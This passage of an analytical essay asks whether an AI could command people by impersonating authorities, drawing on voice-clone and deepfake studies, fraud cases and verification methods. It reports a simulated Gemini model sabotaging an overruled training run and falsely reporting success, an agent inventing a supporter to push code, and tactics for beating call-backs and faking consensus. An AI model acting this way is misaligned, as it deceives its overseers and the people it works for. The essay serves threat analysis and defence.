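But the target of public pressure also learns that the agent is hostile. A maintainer who has just read an attack on himself is likely to examine the agent's next contribution more closely, and other maintainers may do the same. Invented supporters can apply pressure without raising this suspicion as long as they seem independent, as Kumar and Ens did when they pushed for a new XZ maintainer.

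An agent that people already trust may not need invented supporters or public pressure. Lynch and colleagues placed Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in a simulated AI company, where it was a project's main research agent and had become the unofficial technical lead. It objected to a planned training run, and the project's leader overruled it. In one trial, it secretly replaced a file so the run would have no effect, then reported that everything had gone well. It admitted what it had done only when the leader asked direct questions about the run.

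Gemini covertly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 trials. Only one of the 11 other models tested did so, in a single trial. The researchers had searched for scenarios likely to produce bad behaviour, so these figures do not predict what would happen in a real company. In the simulation, the team had already given Gemini access to the files and relied on its reports, so it could deceive them under its own name.

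## Checks that expose an impersonator

Demir caught the Mythos 5 agent by testing its code, so he did not need to know who "miraholt31" was. An employee who gets a payment order on a call has nothing similar to test, because a real chief executive and an impostor can ask for the same transfer in the same words. She has to judge the caller by how he looks and sounds, or find a check that does not depend on either.

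### Sounding like the boss and sounding human

A cloned voice may not sound like the person it copies, or it may sound like that person but not quite human. Someone mimicking your boss sounds human but may not sound much like your boss, while a poor clone may have your boss's pitch and accent but the rhythm of a machine. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) makes the same distinction and treats passing for a particular person as a newer problem than passing for human.

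How closely an impostor must imitate a voice depends on whether the target knows the person being impersonated. Hofling's nurses had never met Dr Smith, so the caller using that name only had to sound human. Molesini knew the lawyer Nastasi, so the false Nastasi also had to sound like him.

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) tested the two things on separate groups of listeners. They took recordings of 220 people in the United States and cloned each voice with ElevenLabs, a cheap commercial service, using only two recordings per speaker. The clips they played averaged about five seconds.

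In the identity experiment, 304 people heard two clips with different words and said whether the same person was speaking. Nobody told them that some of the voices might be synthetic. When both clips were real recordings of one speaker, the typical listener said "same" every time. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of that speaker, the typical listener still said "same" in 83 per cent of trials. For two real people with similar voices, the figure was 11 per cent.

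The other 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and said whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 61 per cent of the clones and 67 per cent of the real voices, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

An employee who isn't thinking about AI is in much the same position as the identity group. She recognises the voice and doesn't ask whether a machine produced it. She might be harder to fool, though, because she can compare the caller with someone she has known for years, while the group compared clips of strangers. There is a little evidence against this. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) mentions an experiment in which listeners heard the cloned voice of a professor they knew. They judged the clone correctly in only 37 per cent of cases, which seems to mean that they usually took it for the professor.

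### How often listeners notice a clone

Listeners did even worse in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025). Fifty people in Britain heard 40 real voices and 40 clones, and labelled 58 per cent of the clones and 62 per cent of the real voices as human, a difference small enough to be chance. In a second experiment with 50 people, the figures were 70 and 72 per cent. The study also tested whether clones sound more human than real people, as some AI-generated faces look more human than photographs of real ones, but found no such effect overall.

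In October 2024, Lavan and colleagues also tested AI voices that were not copied from a specific person. Listeners labelled only about 40 per cent of these as human. With the tools available then, a copy of a real executive's voice would therefore have sounded more convincing on the telephone than an invented voice.

Lavan and colleagues removed breaths, hesitations and background noise from every recording, which may explain why their listeners did worse than Barrington's. In Barrington's experiment, the six recordings that every listener judged correctly were all real and contained noises such as mouth clicks and "um". Listeners also did better with longer clips and unscripted speech, so Barrington and colleagues suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions. The Arup fraudsters avoided such questions by giving their target almost no chance to speak.

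Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 people who played an online game with voices from 138 AI systems. The players spotted 71.2 per cent of the fakes, almost the same as in a 2021 version of the game. They spotted only 61.3 per cent of the fakes from commercial systems, which a fraudster can easily buy access to. Accuracy on real voices had fallen from 72.7 to 64.1 per cent since the 2021 version.

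Müller and Choong conclude that people increasingly distrust real speech, but Lavan's results suggest that people's trust in a real voice depends on which other voices they hear. Lavan's listeners labelled the same 40 human recordings as human 81 per cent of the time when the other voices were the less convincing invented ones, and 62 per cent of the time when the others were clones. The 2026 players heard many newer fakes, which may have made them doubt the real voices.

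The table adds an experiment with recorded video, *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026).

| Experiment | Material | Fakes judged fake | Real recordings judged real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | Voice clones | 61% | 67% |
| Lavan and colleagues, first test of clones | Voice clones | 42% | 62% |
| Lavan and colleagues, second test of clones | Voice clones | 30% | 72% |
| Müller and Choong | Many kinds of synthetic voice | 71% | 64% |
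| *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* | Deepfake video | 72% | 79% |

Even the better figures are too low to protect a company. Suppose an employee gets one fake call for every thousand genuine ones and judges them as accurately as Barrington's listeners did. She has a 61 per cent chance of catching the fake, but she will also suspect about 326 of the genuine callers, and will soon learn to ignore her suspicions. In practice she would probably suspect fewer callers, genuine or fake, because half the clips in the experiment were fake and the listeners gave them their full attention.

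Software did better in Müller and Choong's game, with 94.5 per cent accuracy. They caution that such detectors often fail on unfamiliar AI systems, and a fraudster can choose a new one.

### Faces on a live call

A video call gives the target more to examine, but this may not help much. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, people were almost exactly as confident about deepfakes as about real videos, although they were wrong about deepfakes more often. Feeling sure about a face is therefore not a reliable sign of being right. The University of Florida (2026) reports that people judged about two-thirds of videos correctly, while detection programs did no better than chance. With still pictures, people did no better than chance, and the programs were up to 97 per cent accurate.

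*You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026) reports measurements of viewers' brain activity and eye movements as they watched silent videos, some showing familiar people. Their responses to deepfakes did not clearly differ from their responses to real videos, but their responses to lookalikes did. This fits the distinction between the two tests, since the viewers seem to have reacted to the wrong person but not to a synthetic version of the right one.

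All these people watched or listened to recordings. On a live call, the target can also ask the caller to do something. There seems to be no published experiment on how well people judge a live caller who uses software to show someone else's face, but *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) tested how well software does. Six volunteers took part in 108 live sessions. In 36 of them they appeared as themselves, and in the rest one of two programs replaced their faces in real time. Each volunteer sat still for two seconds, then followed random instructions, such as to turn their head, smile or cover part of their face.

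When the volunteers sat still, the detector gave a randomly chosen fake session a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen genuine one 88 per cent of the time. This rose to 99 per cent when the researchers averaged its scores over the movements. The complete system, which also checked whether people followed the instructions, missed about 3 per cent of the fakes and rejected 11 per cent of the genuine sessions.

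Covering the face with a hand was the exception. Earlier research had found that this exposed face swaps, but against FaceFusion, one of the two programs, it worked less well than sitting still. The researchers had turned on a FaceFusion setting designed to handle objects in front of the face, which may explain the result, but they did not test the program without it.

Almost any request for a gesture would expose a recording like the one the Arup fraudsters probably played, but a live face swap can turn its head when asked because it follows a real person's movements. Asking for a gesture therefore works only until the software can reproduce that gesture. The Germans' switch to women controllers in 1943 had the same weakness.

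### A question about a book

In July 2024 an executive at the carmaker Ferrari received WhatsApp messages that seemed to come from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, but not from his usual number. *Ferrari exec foils deepfake attempt by asking the scammer a question* (Lepido, 2024) reports that the sender mentioned a big acquisition, asked for discretion and told the executive to be ready to sign a nondisclosure agreement from a lawyer. The sender also claimed that Italy's market regulator already knew about the deal.

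The executive then received a call in a voice that convincingly imitated Vigna's southern Italian accent. The caller said he was using another telephone because the matter was confidential, and that the deal required a currency hedge, a transaction that protects against changes in exchange rates. The request made the executive suspicious, and he began to notice slightly mechanical intonations. He said, "Sorry, Benedetto, but I need to identify you," and the call ended abruptly after he asked for the title of a book that Vigna had recommended to him a few days earlier.

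This account comes from unnamed people familiar with the episode, and Ferrari declined to comment. If it is accurate, the voice sounded like Vigna but not perfectly human, and the flaw helped prompt the question. The question would have worked against a flawless voice too, because an impostor can learn how Vigna speaks from his public appearances but not what he said to a colleague in private that week.

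A question like this fails if the answer has leaked. Someone who had broken into Vigna's messages might have found the title there, and an AI assistant with access to them could have found it in seconds. An impostor could also get the answer from the real person. While one caller kept the executive talking, an accomplice posing as the executive could have messaged Vigna to ask which book he had meant. The Ferrari caller gave himself away by hanging up, but a calmer one might have said he had no time for games, and a junior employee might then have apologised instead of insisting on an answer.

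Junior employees often can't check an executive's identity by asking about private memories, because a clerk who has never spoken to the chief financial officer shares none with him. The company could give the two of them a code word, but it would have to keep the word secret from everyone else, and the clerk would have to change it if she ever said it to an impostor.

### Calling back

An independent check confirms an order through a contact or channel that the person giving the order did not supply. For example, if an executive seems to call an employee and order a payment, she can hang up, find his number in the company directory, and call him to ask whether he wants it. She can do this even if she has never met him, and she doesn't have to judge whether the first caller sounded like him. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) argues that people can no longer rely on recognising a voice,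 because it can be counterfeit.

The source of the phone number matters. A number in the suspicious email is a different channel, but the impostor supplied it. Replying to an executive's genuine email address is no better if a fraudster has taken over the account. Fusu would have had the same problem if he had asked his father to confirm the edict.

A company can also give the check to someone the impostor hasn't spoken to. At a New York investment bank, for example, the back office stopped a payment to the false lawyer. Someone who hasn't promised to keep a secret or spent half an hour with a friendly impostor posing as the chief executive may find it easier to say no.

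A call-back can reach the right person and still get the wrong answer if that person has been deceived, as Molesini was, or has a reason to lie, as the real Dmitry's mother did. The check works only if it reaches the person whose authority the order depends on and that person tells the truth.

### Digital signatures and personhood credentials

A digital signature can replace the telephone call. An executive keeps a secret number, called a private key, on a card or other device, and software combines it with the text of an order to produce the signature. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature was made with that private key for exactly this text. Changing one digit of the account number makes the signature invalid. Estonian citizens, for example, can use their national identity card to sign contracts online (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024, *Personhood credentials*).

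The signature shows only that someone used the executive's key. It is still valid if a thief has the device or an assistant signs on the executive's behalf. The First Emperor's seal had the same weakness. The company also needs a separate record of what each executive may approve, because the head of marketing's signature can be valid on an acquisition he has no authority to make.

Adler and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Microsoft and several universities, propose personhood credentials, which let someone prove online that they are a real person without revealing which person. A trusted issuer, such as a government, first checks that the applicant is human and has not already received a credential from it. This check relies on something done offline, such as appearing in person or having earlier applied for a passport. The holder can then prove to a website that they have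 a valid credential without showing it. Each website sees a different pseudonym, so websites can't use the credential to link a person's accounts, even with the issuer's help.

Adler and colleagues say AI systems cannot pass as a person offline or break the best cryptography, and the proposal relies on both limits. The second depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently, such as factoring very large numbers, though nobody has proved that an efficient method is impossible.

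Such credentials would be most useful against someone posing as many people. If the website that hosts myNetwork allowed one account per credential, the Mythos 5 agent would have needed two people's credentials to hold accounts as both miraholt31 and Lena Brandt. Adler and colleagues want several competing issuers, so that none becomes too powerful, which means a person could hold more than one credential. But the number would stay small, and a website could prevent a banned user from returning indefinitely under new names.

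Personhood credentials would do much less against a false chief executive. Adler and colleagues write that the credentials "by default cannot validate a holder's legal identity". The fraudsters behind the Arup call were presumably human and could have truthfully proved it. The employee needed to know whether the caller was the chief financial officer and whether that officer could order the payments. Proof that the caller was human would have settled neither question, and might even have reassured the employee.

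A credential also doesn't show that its holder is acting freely, or acting at all. Molesini was a real person, but fraudsters had tricked him into giving the order. Someone can also present a valid credential under threat, or lend it for money. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear if websites set no limits, with people verifying accounts and then handing them to AI systems. Some Americans rented their identities to North Korea's remote workers, which suggests that willing people would not be hard to find. Limits on each credential and regular renewal would make this more expensive, but wouldn't stop an AI that needs only one account.

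Some handovers would be legitimate. Adler and colleagues suggest that people could use their credentials to vouch for AI assistants, and lose that ability on a website if they failed to deal with harm the assistant caused. The credential would then mean that a human had accepted some responsibility for the AI's messages.

Adler and colleagues name British Columbia's Person Credential as a particularly relevant existing scheme and also mention the European Union's planned digital identity wallets. By the time they wrote, some governments had restricted Worldcoin, a private scheme for proving personhood, over its collection of personal data, though some had since lifted the restrictions.

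### Whether better AI defeats every check

A critic can argue that all these defences are temporary, because if AI keeps improving, it will eventually pass any test that a person can pass. Cloned voices already pass for real ones in some experiments, face-swapping software can now handle a hand in front of the face, and an AI that had read enough of an executive's correspondence could answer questions about books mentioned in it.

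This is probably right about tests of the imitation itself, but a call-back doesn't test the imitation. When an employee dials the chief financial officer's real number, the officer can say whether he ordered the payment, even if the earlier caller copied his voice perfectly. A digital signature is similar, since copying the officer's voice doesn't give an impostor the officer's private key.

The reply assumes that the employee makes the call and that it reaches the officer. A better imitation gives her less reason for doubt, which can make her less likely to call. Even if she has doubts, she may not act on them. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) cites research by Tu and colleagues, who found that people often comply with scam calls even after expressing suspicion. It also notes that people in a hurry tend to rely on mental shortcuts instead of checking systematically. The Ferrari executive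 apologised before he questioned a man he thought might be his boss. A more junior employee has more to lose by questioning a caller who turns out to be genuine.

A company can remove some of this pressure by requiring a call-back for every large payment to a new account. The employee can then follow a rule without having to accuse anyone of fraud. But the real executives have to accept the delay every time. If they get angry, staff may start ignoring the rule, as the nurses in Hofling's study ignored theirs.

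An AI could also attack the channel used for the check. It could take over the company's telephone system, redirect the employee's call to itself and answer in the officer's voice, or it could change the directory to give her a false number. This would require skill at both hacking and imitation, and the UK AISI incident suggests that the same system may have some of both. Walking to the officer's desk would defeat this attack, but the Arup employee was in Hong Kong and the officer was in Britain. Checking with several people through separate channels would make the attack harder but would add more delay.

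Because of that cost, no company will confirm every order. An impostor who learns the limit above which a company confirms orders can keep his requests below it, but he then gets less from each one and has to deceive people more often.

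## Why a single deception differs from lasting authority

Each new deception gives people another chance to catch an impostor, while a real ruler can give orders every day without that risk. The table compares the main cases by what the impostor obtained and how long the deception lasted.

| Case | Authority used | Channel | Act obtained | Duration | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False Quanta | A real supplier's | Email, forged papers | Payments of over $120 million | About two years, perhaps as two separate frauds | Google says it detected the fraud; Facebook has not explained |
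| Arup | The chief financial officer's | Email, video call, instant messages | 15 transfers, HK$200 million | One to two weeks | The employee contacted head office |
| Fideuram | The parent company's chief executive's, backed by a known lawyer | WhatsApp, telephone, email | Transfers of about €95 million | At most nine or 17 days | Internal controls |
| New York indictment (alleged) | Many chief executives' and lawyers' | Messages, telephone, video | Payments of about $129 million | About 20 months, with new identities for each company | Varied; one bank's back office stopped a payment |
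| Ferrari | The chief executive's | WhatsApp, telephone | None | A few messages and a call | A private question |
| Hofling's nurses | A doctor's | Telephone | 21 of 22 nurses set out to give an overdose | Up to ten minutes | Researchers stopped the trial |
| Mount Washington | A police officer's | Telephone | Detention, search and assault | About three and a half hours | The manager telephoned her superior |
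| Operation Corona | German controllers' | Radio | Some fighters landed early | One night at a time | Real controllers contradicted the orders |
| Edict of 210 BC (disputed) | A dead emperor's | Sealed letter | The heir's suicide | Several weeks | The plotters announced the emperor's death |
| False Dmitry | A dead prince's | In person | The Russian throne | 11 months | Nobles killed him |
| Jia Tan | None at first, then a maintainer's | Email and code | Power to publish software releases | About 29 months | Slow logins exposed the backdoor |
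| "Andrew M." | None over the employer; a real person's clean record | Remote work | A job and its wages | About 13 months | The FBI searched a helper's home |
| Mythos 5 agent | None; an invented reviewer vouched for it | Messages and code | None; the maintainer rejected the code | About 34 hours | A bystander tested the code |

The deception at Fideuram lasted at most nine days if its chairman resigned on 4 March, as La Verità reports, or 17 days if he resigned on 12 March, as il Giornale reports. It may have needed much less time, since Forbes Italia's *Fideuram, 95 milioni trasferiti dopo un falso messaggio del ceo Messina* (2026) reports that the money was gone within a few hours.

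Impostors who used a living superior's name lasted at most about two weeks with any one target. False Dmitry, Jia Tan and "Andrew M." lasted much longer, and nobody was in a good position to disown them. The prince whom False Dmitry claimed to be was dead, Tan was invented, and the real Andrew M. did not know someone was using his name. The false Quanta is an exception, because the real company could have exposed it at any time.

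The table probably makes false identities look shorter-lived than they are, because it can't include the ones that nobody has discovered.

### Each order is another risk

Suppose someone poses as a company's finance director, and each contact with staff independently carries a 5 per cent chance of exposure. The impostor then has about a 36 per cent chance (0.95²⁰) of remaining undetected after 20 contacts, and about a 0.6 per cent chance (0.95¹⁰⁰) after 100.

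The 5 per cent is an illustration, since nobody has measured the real figure. If a better imitation cut the risk to 1 per cent per contact, the identity would have a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 contacts and a 0.7 per cent chance of surviving 500. Improving the imitation delays exposure, but someone who wants to run an organisation for years needs a risk per contact very close to zero.

In practice, contacts are not independent, because some workplaces check far more than others and an impostor who has survived many contacts has probably found a careless one. Suppose the risk of detection per contact is 1 per cent in half of all companies and 9 per cent in the other half. The average is still 5 per cent, but the chance of surviving 100 contacts in a randomly chosen company rises from 0.006 to about 0.18. This may partly explain why Jia Tan lasted so long, since the project had one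 overworked maintainer and Tan's early patches contained nothing for him to find.

The risk of exposure can also grow as an impostor reaches more people, because they can compare what he has told them. A single deceived employee can't do this, but 20 employees form 190 pairs, and if one pair finds a contradiction, they can alert the others.

When an impostor makes separate attempts on different targets, however, more attempts raise the chance of success, because only one has to work. If each attempt has a 0.1 per cent chance of success, the chance that 3,000 attempts all fail is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so the chance of at least one success is about 95 per cent. This assumes that every attempt has the same chance and that no attempt affects another. The New York indictment implies a success rate roughly ten times as high as the one assumed here.

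But a failed attempt can affect later ones if the target warns other people. If a warning after the first 500 attempts made every later target refuse, the chance of at least one success would fall from 95 to 39 per cent. If the warning only halved the later success rate, the chance would fall to 83 per cent. Warnings often fail to reach other targets, as happened with the restaurants that received hoax police calls. Attempts can also fail together without any warning. For example, 3,000 copies of one AI using the same script might all fail against the same bank procedure.

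A real leader also benefits from earlier orders in a way an impostor doesn't. *Laws and Authority* (Mailath, Morris and Postlewaite, 2016) models three people who must repeatedly agree on one of two actions. They start by following the majority. If the majority is wrong and one person dissented, they follow the dissenter until he is wrong and the other two are right. If one person judges correctly 90 per cent of the time and the other two 60 per cent, the better judge ends up in charge about 77 per cent of the time.

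Someone impersonating a finance director could give excellent orders for a month, but the staff would credit the real director with them, and the impostor would lose the benefit of that record once the staff discovered him. Tan's good patches, by contrast, built up Tan's own reputation, which is one advantage of inventing a person over impersonating a real one.

### Obeying because others obey

People often obey a ruler because they expect everyone else to obey him. *Rational Ritual* (Chwe, 2001) treats this as a coordination problem, in which each person wants to take part only if enough others do. Someone might join a protest of 10,000 people but stay at home if only ten are going, because the police can easily arrest ten. Similarly, an official who dislikes the ruler may still obey if he expects his colleagues to, since refusing alone would be dangerous.

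To coordinate, people need to know what the others know. If each of two friends will go to a protest only with the other, each has to see the announcement, know that the other has seen it, know that the other knows this, and so on. Chwe calls this common knowledge. He argues that coronations, royal tours and other public ceremonies help rulers partly because everyone in the crowd can see that everyone else is watching.

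He illustrates the difference with the 1996 Republican primary in Iowa, when Bob Dole's campaign paid for more than 10,000 telephone calls attacking a rival. A spokesperson said the calls matched the campaign's television advertisements. But viewers knew that many other people were watching the same advertisement, while people who answered the telephone did not know how many others had received the call. Likewise, if an AI telephones 10,000 employees separately, they do not know that they are part of a large audience.

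Mailath and colleagues give the example of a new speed limit. Driving fast is worth 1 to each driver because it saves time. Speeding also carries an expected penalty of 2*x*, where *x* is the share of drivers who obey the limit, because a speeding driver is easier to catch when few others speed. The gain from speeding is therefore 1 − 2*x*, so everyone does better to obey if more than half the drivers obey, and to speed if fewer than half do. The same limit can be fully effective or useless, depending on what drivers expect of each other.

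A secret order cannot change expectations in this way. Suppose an AI posing as a minister calls one of 50 guards at a ministry and tells him to lock out his commander. The guard may believe the caller completely, but he also has to consider what the other 49 will do. They have not heard the order, so they will probably side with the commander. If he asks for their help, he has to tell them about the order, and they may check it.

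The Arup employee did not face this problem, because he could make the transfers without help. He also had good reason to expect that his colleagues would obey the chief financial officer, since the real officer had held that position openly. The fraudsters relied on that shared expectation to get one employee to send money. They could not have made the finance department accept a new chief, because their secret messages could not create a new shared expectation.

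An AI might try to get round this by calling all 50 guards and telling each one that the others have already agreed. Chwe quotes Michael Polanyi, who argued that a group can obey someone merely because each member supposes that the others will. The supposition does not have to be true at first. If every guard believed the lie, they would all turn up to lock out the commander, and each would see that the others really were taking part.

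Large numbers of people can be wrong about what others think. Chwe cites a 1972 survey in which 15 per cent of white Americans favoured racial segregation, but 72 per cent thought most white people in their area did. An AI that could make 50 calls at once could spread such a false belief faster than a human impostor. But if each call carried a 5 per cent risk of exposure, the AI would have only about an 8 per cent chance of completing all 50 undetected. Once the guards had gathered, the order would be public, and the real minister could contradict it in front of all of them.

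False Dmitry shows that an impostor can sometimes pass this stage. He gave orders openly, and some nobles obeyed without believing his story. In Chwe's terms, they could have obeyed because they expected others to accept him. But publicity also helps people resist. Chwe notes that crowds at public executions sometimes rescued the prisoner, because the gathering that displayed the state's power also let people see that others were angry.

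Coordination does not explain every case of obedience. Hofling's nurses acted alone and mostly followed a medical routine, so they did not need to guess what others would do. Other people's behaviour matters most when an order needs several people's cooperation or when refusing it would be risky. Even ordinary law may depend partly on it. Chwe, writing for CASBS, a research centre at Stanford University, cites the legal scholar Richard McAdams's argument that people obey laws to a surprising extent because others do.

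### Answering a challenge and punishing refusal

If a clerk questions an order from a real finance director, the director can repeat it in person or ask a colleague to confirm it. The clerk then has more reason to trust the next order. An impostor can also answer questions, and the alleged "Lawyer Call" script contained answers to likely objections. An AI could probably do this better than a person with a script. But an impostor gains nothing from a real check, which either fails to reach the right person or exposes him.

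Punishment is harder to fake than an answer. Mailath and colleagues describe a frail Mafia don who orders a subordinate to commit a murder. The subordinate is not afraid of the don himself, but he expects others to kill him if he refuses. Someone imitating the don's voice can exploit the same fear. But if the subordinate refuses anyway, the impostor also has to deceive the others into carrying out the punishment. Chwe makes the related point that people usually want to help punish someone only if others will too.

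At Mount Washington, a cook and a maintenance man refused the supposed police officer's instructions, and he could do nothing to them. The messenger with the forged edict had more power because real officials would enforce it, and Meng Tian was imprisoned when he refused to obey. Real force can back a false order if the people who control that force accept the order.

People can stop obeying a genuine authority too. Mailath and colleagues say the US Supreme Court's positions on school desegregation in the 1950s reflected concern about how much authority it would lose if people ignored its decision. But a judge keeps her office even when people ignore her ruling, so she can choose a more acceptable ruling, wait, or ask other institutions for support. An impostor may lose all authority the first time someone asks why refusing to obey had no consequences.

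### When the real person speaks

Mailath and colleagues define a person as having authority over an outcome if he can send a message that makes the others produce it, whatever private information they have and whatever anyone else says. By this strict definition, the fake chief financial officer at Arup had no authority over the payments, because his instructions worked only while nobody from head office said they were fake.

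A denial does not always restore order immediately, as German controllers found during Operation Corona. The real person's denial can settle the matter only if the organisation has a channel on which he can prove who he is.

An impostor can also choose someone who is unable or unwilling to object. False Dmitry used a dead prince's name, and the prince's mother publicly accepted him. An AI that controlled a leader's correspondence might keep questions from reaching the leader, much as the plotters around the First Emperor's carriage did. But the longer the leader stays out of sight, the more people will ask to see him. A modern president who made no public appearances and met no visitors for several weeks would attract far more attention than the emperor did in his carriage.

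### What a short deception can leave behind

An impostor does not need lasting obedience if he gains something that remains useful after people discover the lie. The most common example in the table is money, which can pay for workers.

But payments can remain reversible for some time, and the authorities helped to recover more than half of what Fideuram sent. Il Giornale also reports that someone posing as Italy's defence minister asked the businessman Massimo Moratti for €1 million to free two hostages who did not exist. Prosecutors later recovered almost all of it. Money therefore partly passes the test, because it can give an impostor lasting resources, but none of the fraudsters in the table is known to have used it to build an organisation that obeyed him.

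A false order can also put a real ally into office. Michael Baurmann observes that legal systems contain rules that give particular people the authority to act. If an impostor's false order gives his ally authority under such a rule, people obey the ally because of his office, and the impostor no longer has to pose as anyone.

Once the ally is in office, people may accept him without approving of him. In *Social Yes; Contract No*, the political scientist Russell Hardin (2014) argues that the idea of a contract misdescribes a constitution, because no outside party enforces it. In *Interview with Russell Hardin* (Buarque and Lattman-Weltman, 2013), he called acquiescence "the main story" of democracy, giving the example of the roughly 40 per cent of Americans who do not vote and live with the result. If Hardin is right, an ally with a questionable appointment needs most people to get on with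 their lives, whether or not they think the appointment was proper.

An appointment gained by forgery is hard to keep once someone discovers the forgery. If a forged email in a chief executive's name made someone head of security, the chief executive could dismiss him the same day. The edict of 210 BC avoided this problem because the emperor was dead and the rightful heir died soon after. It is the clearest example in the table, but historians dispute whether the forgery happened. Jia Tan's promotion is better documented. Collin did give Tan a maintainer's powers, but Tan lost them soon after Freund found the backdoor.

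An impostor's decisions can outlast him if other people want to keep them, and his favours can strengthen real people who no longer need him. False Dmitry brought the Romanovs back from exile, and one of them became tsar seven years after his death, though Dmitry gained nothing from this.

Access rights are less visible than an official position. A password or an administrator's account keeps working until somebody cancels it, and computer systems do not normally recheck whether the original request was genuine. Before it can cancel that access, the organisation has to find out what it gave away, which may take longer than discovering the impostor. Tan's backdoor would even have given access that no administrator had granted.

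The North Korean case is stronger evidence that even temporary access can be valuable. One worker took controlled military files from a defence contractor, and closing his account could not erase his copies or what he had learned from them. Access is also especially useful to an AI, because software can use an account directly, without a launderer or a human accomplice. If the account contains a leader's messages, the AI can use them to make its next impersonation more convincing and reduce the risk of exposure with each contact.

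Finally, an impostor may need only one act that nobody can undo. Hofling's nurses would have given their patients the overdose before Dr Smith was due to arrive. But most irreversible acts do not give the impostor lasting power. The assault at Mount Washington permanently harmed the victim but left the caller with no more control over the restaurant than before. In Sima Qian's account, Fusu's death did help the plotters gain lasting power, because it removed the heir when they had another prince ready to take the throne.

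## Whether borrowed authority answers the objection

The critic says an AI could not command people as a ruler does, because nobody recognises it as someone entitled to give orders. Written out in steps, the reply from impersonation runs as follows:

1. People who carry out an order act on what they believe about who gave it.
2. An AI can make them believe that someone entitled to give the order gave it.
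3. So an AI can get people to carry out its orders.
4. An AI needs nothing more than this to cause a catastrophe.
5. So an AI's lack of a recognised identity does not protect anyone.

The frauds are good evidence that a false identity can get some people to carry out some orders. But the argument has a gap, because a catastrophe would need particular people to carry out particular orders, and an impostor may be unable to get them to do it.

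How far the argument reaches therefore depends on whether the AI is trying to get people to perform a physical act, cause a catastrophe through them, or rule them. Bales distinguishes power over people from what he calls power-to, the capacity to do a broad range of things. An AI that tricks one technician has power over him only briefly, but could gain a lasting power to do something new. Ruling requires lasting power over many people.

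### Orders that people judge for themselves

People consider what they have been told to do as well as who they believe is speaking. Most of the nurses in Rank and Jacobson's study refused to give an overdose of Valium, although the caller used the name of a doctor they knew. In the telephone version of Milgram's experiment, participants knew who was on the line, and most still stopped early.

A defender can narrow the claim to cases where a person can't judge an order and can carry it out alone. In those cases, the order's apparent source often determines whether the person obeys. This narrower claim covers the Arup employee and the restaurant managers, and it is enough to explain how a phone call can cause a physical act.

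The narrower claim is less useful for explaining a catastrophe. People who work with the most dangerous materials and machines usually have training that helps them recognise a dangerous order. In that respect a virologist is more like a nurse who knows what Valium does than a restaurant manager who has never read a police manual. An AI could split the work so that each person saw only a harmless part. Nearly all of Milgram's participants continued under a similar division of labour, in which somebody else pressed the switch. But the AI would then have to deceive more people, any of whom might ask what the work was for.

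### Criminals with AI tools, and AI acting alone

Human criminals seem to have run nearly all the frauds, so a critic can say that these cases are mostly evidence about people who use AI rather than about AI itself.

This is partly right, but the hardest part of the criminals' work for an AI to take over would be receiving and moving the money. Their role is therefore a better reason to doubt that an AI could complete such a fraud than to doubt that it could deceive the target. In the UK AISI incident, an agent did the deceptive work by itself, though it failed to get its code accepted.

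Persuasion experiments give some idea of how well AI handles the conversation itself. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. In most of them, the persuader tried to convince a stranger of a position on a British policy question in a text chat that typically lasted 14 minutes. The strangers rated their agreement out of 100 before and after.

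Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, randomly chosen members of the public raised agreement by 4.7 points and professional canvassers by 6.9. Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised it by 8.3 points, and the AI systems by about 13. Many of the debaters then spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Their scores rose by about a point afterwards, which could have been chance.

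In a separate experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with an AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser by about 7 pence.

These experiments measured persuasion rather than obedience. Nobody posed as the participant's boss, gave an order or asked for secrecy, and the largest sacrifice was £1. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, so an AI might do less well when competing against a colleague whom the target already trusts. Hackenburg and colleagues also tested only text and point out that authentication systems may keep a persuasive AI from reaching its targets.

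The AI's effect on participants' opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted them again five to ten months later. This would be a serious problem for anyone who wanted lasting support, though hardly for a fraudster who needs one payment today. The researchers do not know whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

An impostor would also have trouble using the AI's main advantage, which seems to have been how much information it could deliver. It wrote replies averaging 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the debaters who had trained against it. A chief executive who answered every question instantly with 300 words would seem very strange, so an AI posing as one would have to write shorter, slower replies.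 It would still be about as persuasive as an elite debater, and probably more persuasive than most fraudsters, and it could hold many such conversations at once.

The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants felt lied to. People who miss false claims about public policy may also miss them in a fraudster's story about a secret acquisition. But the participants had no particular reason to investigate, whereas an employee about to send millions of pounds does.

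### Dennett's counterfeit people

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that AI systems that pass for human online threatened much more than companies' money. In a 2023 essay in *The Atlantic*, which Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes at length, he called them "counterfeit people". He compared making them to counterfeiting money, which governments have long punished severely because it undermines trust, and wanted to outlaw both making counterfeit people and passing them on.

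Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, connects this argument with Dennett's older idea of the "intentional stance", in which we predict and explain something's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and aims. Dennett thought people take this stance towards almost anything that talks sensibly, and that even experts can hardly resist doing so. If he was right, an AI that writes well has an advantage, because its targets have to make an effort to doubt that it is a person. Demir's assumption that he was arguing with a human hacker fits this.

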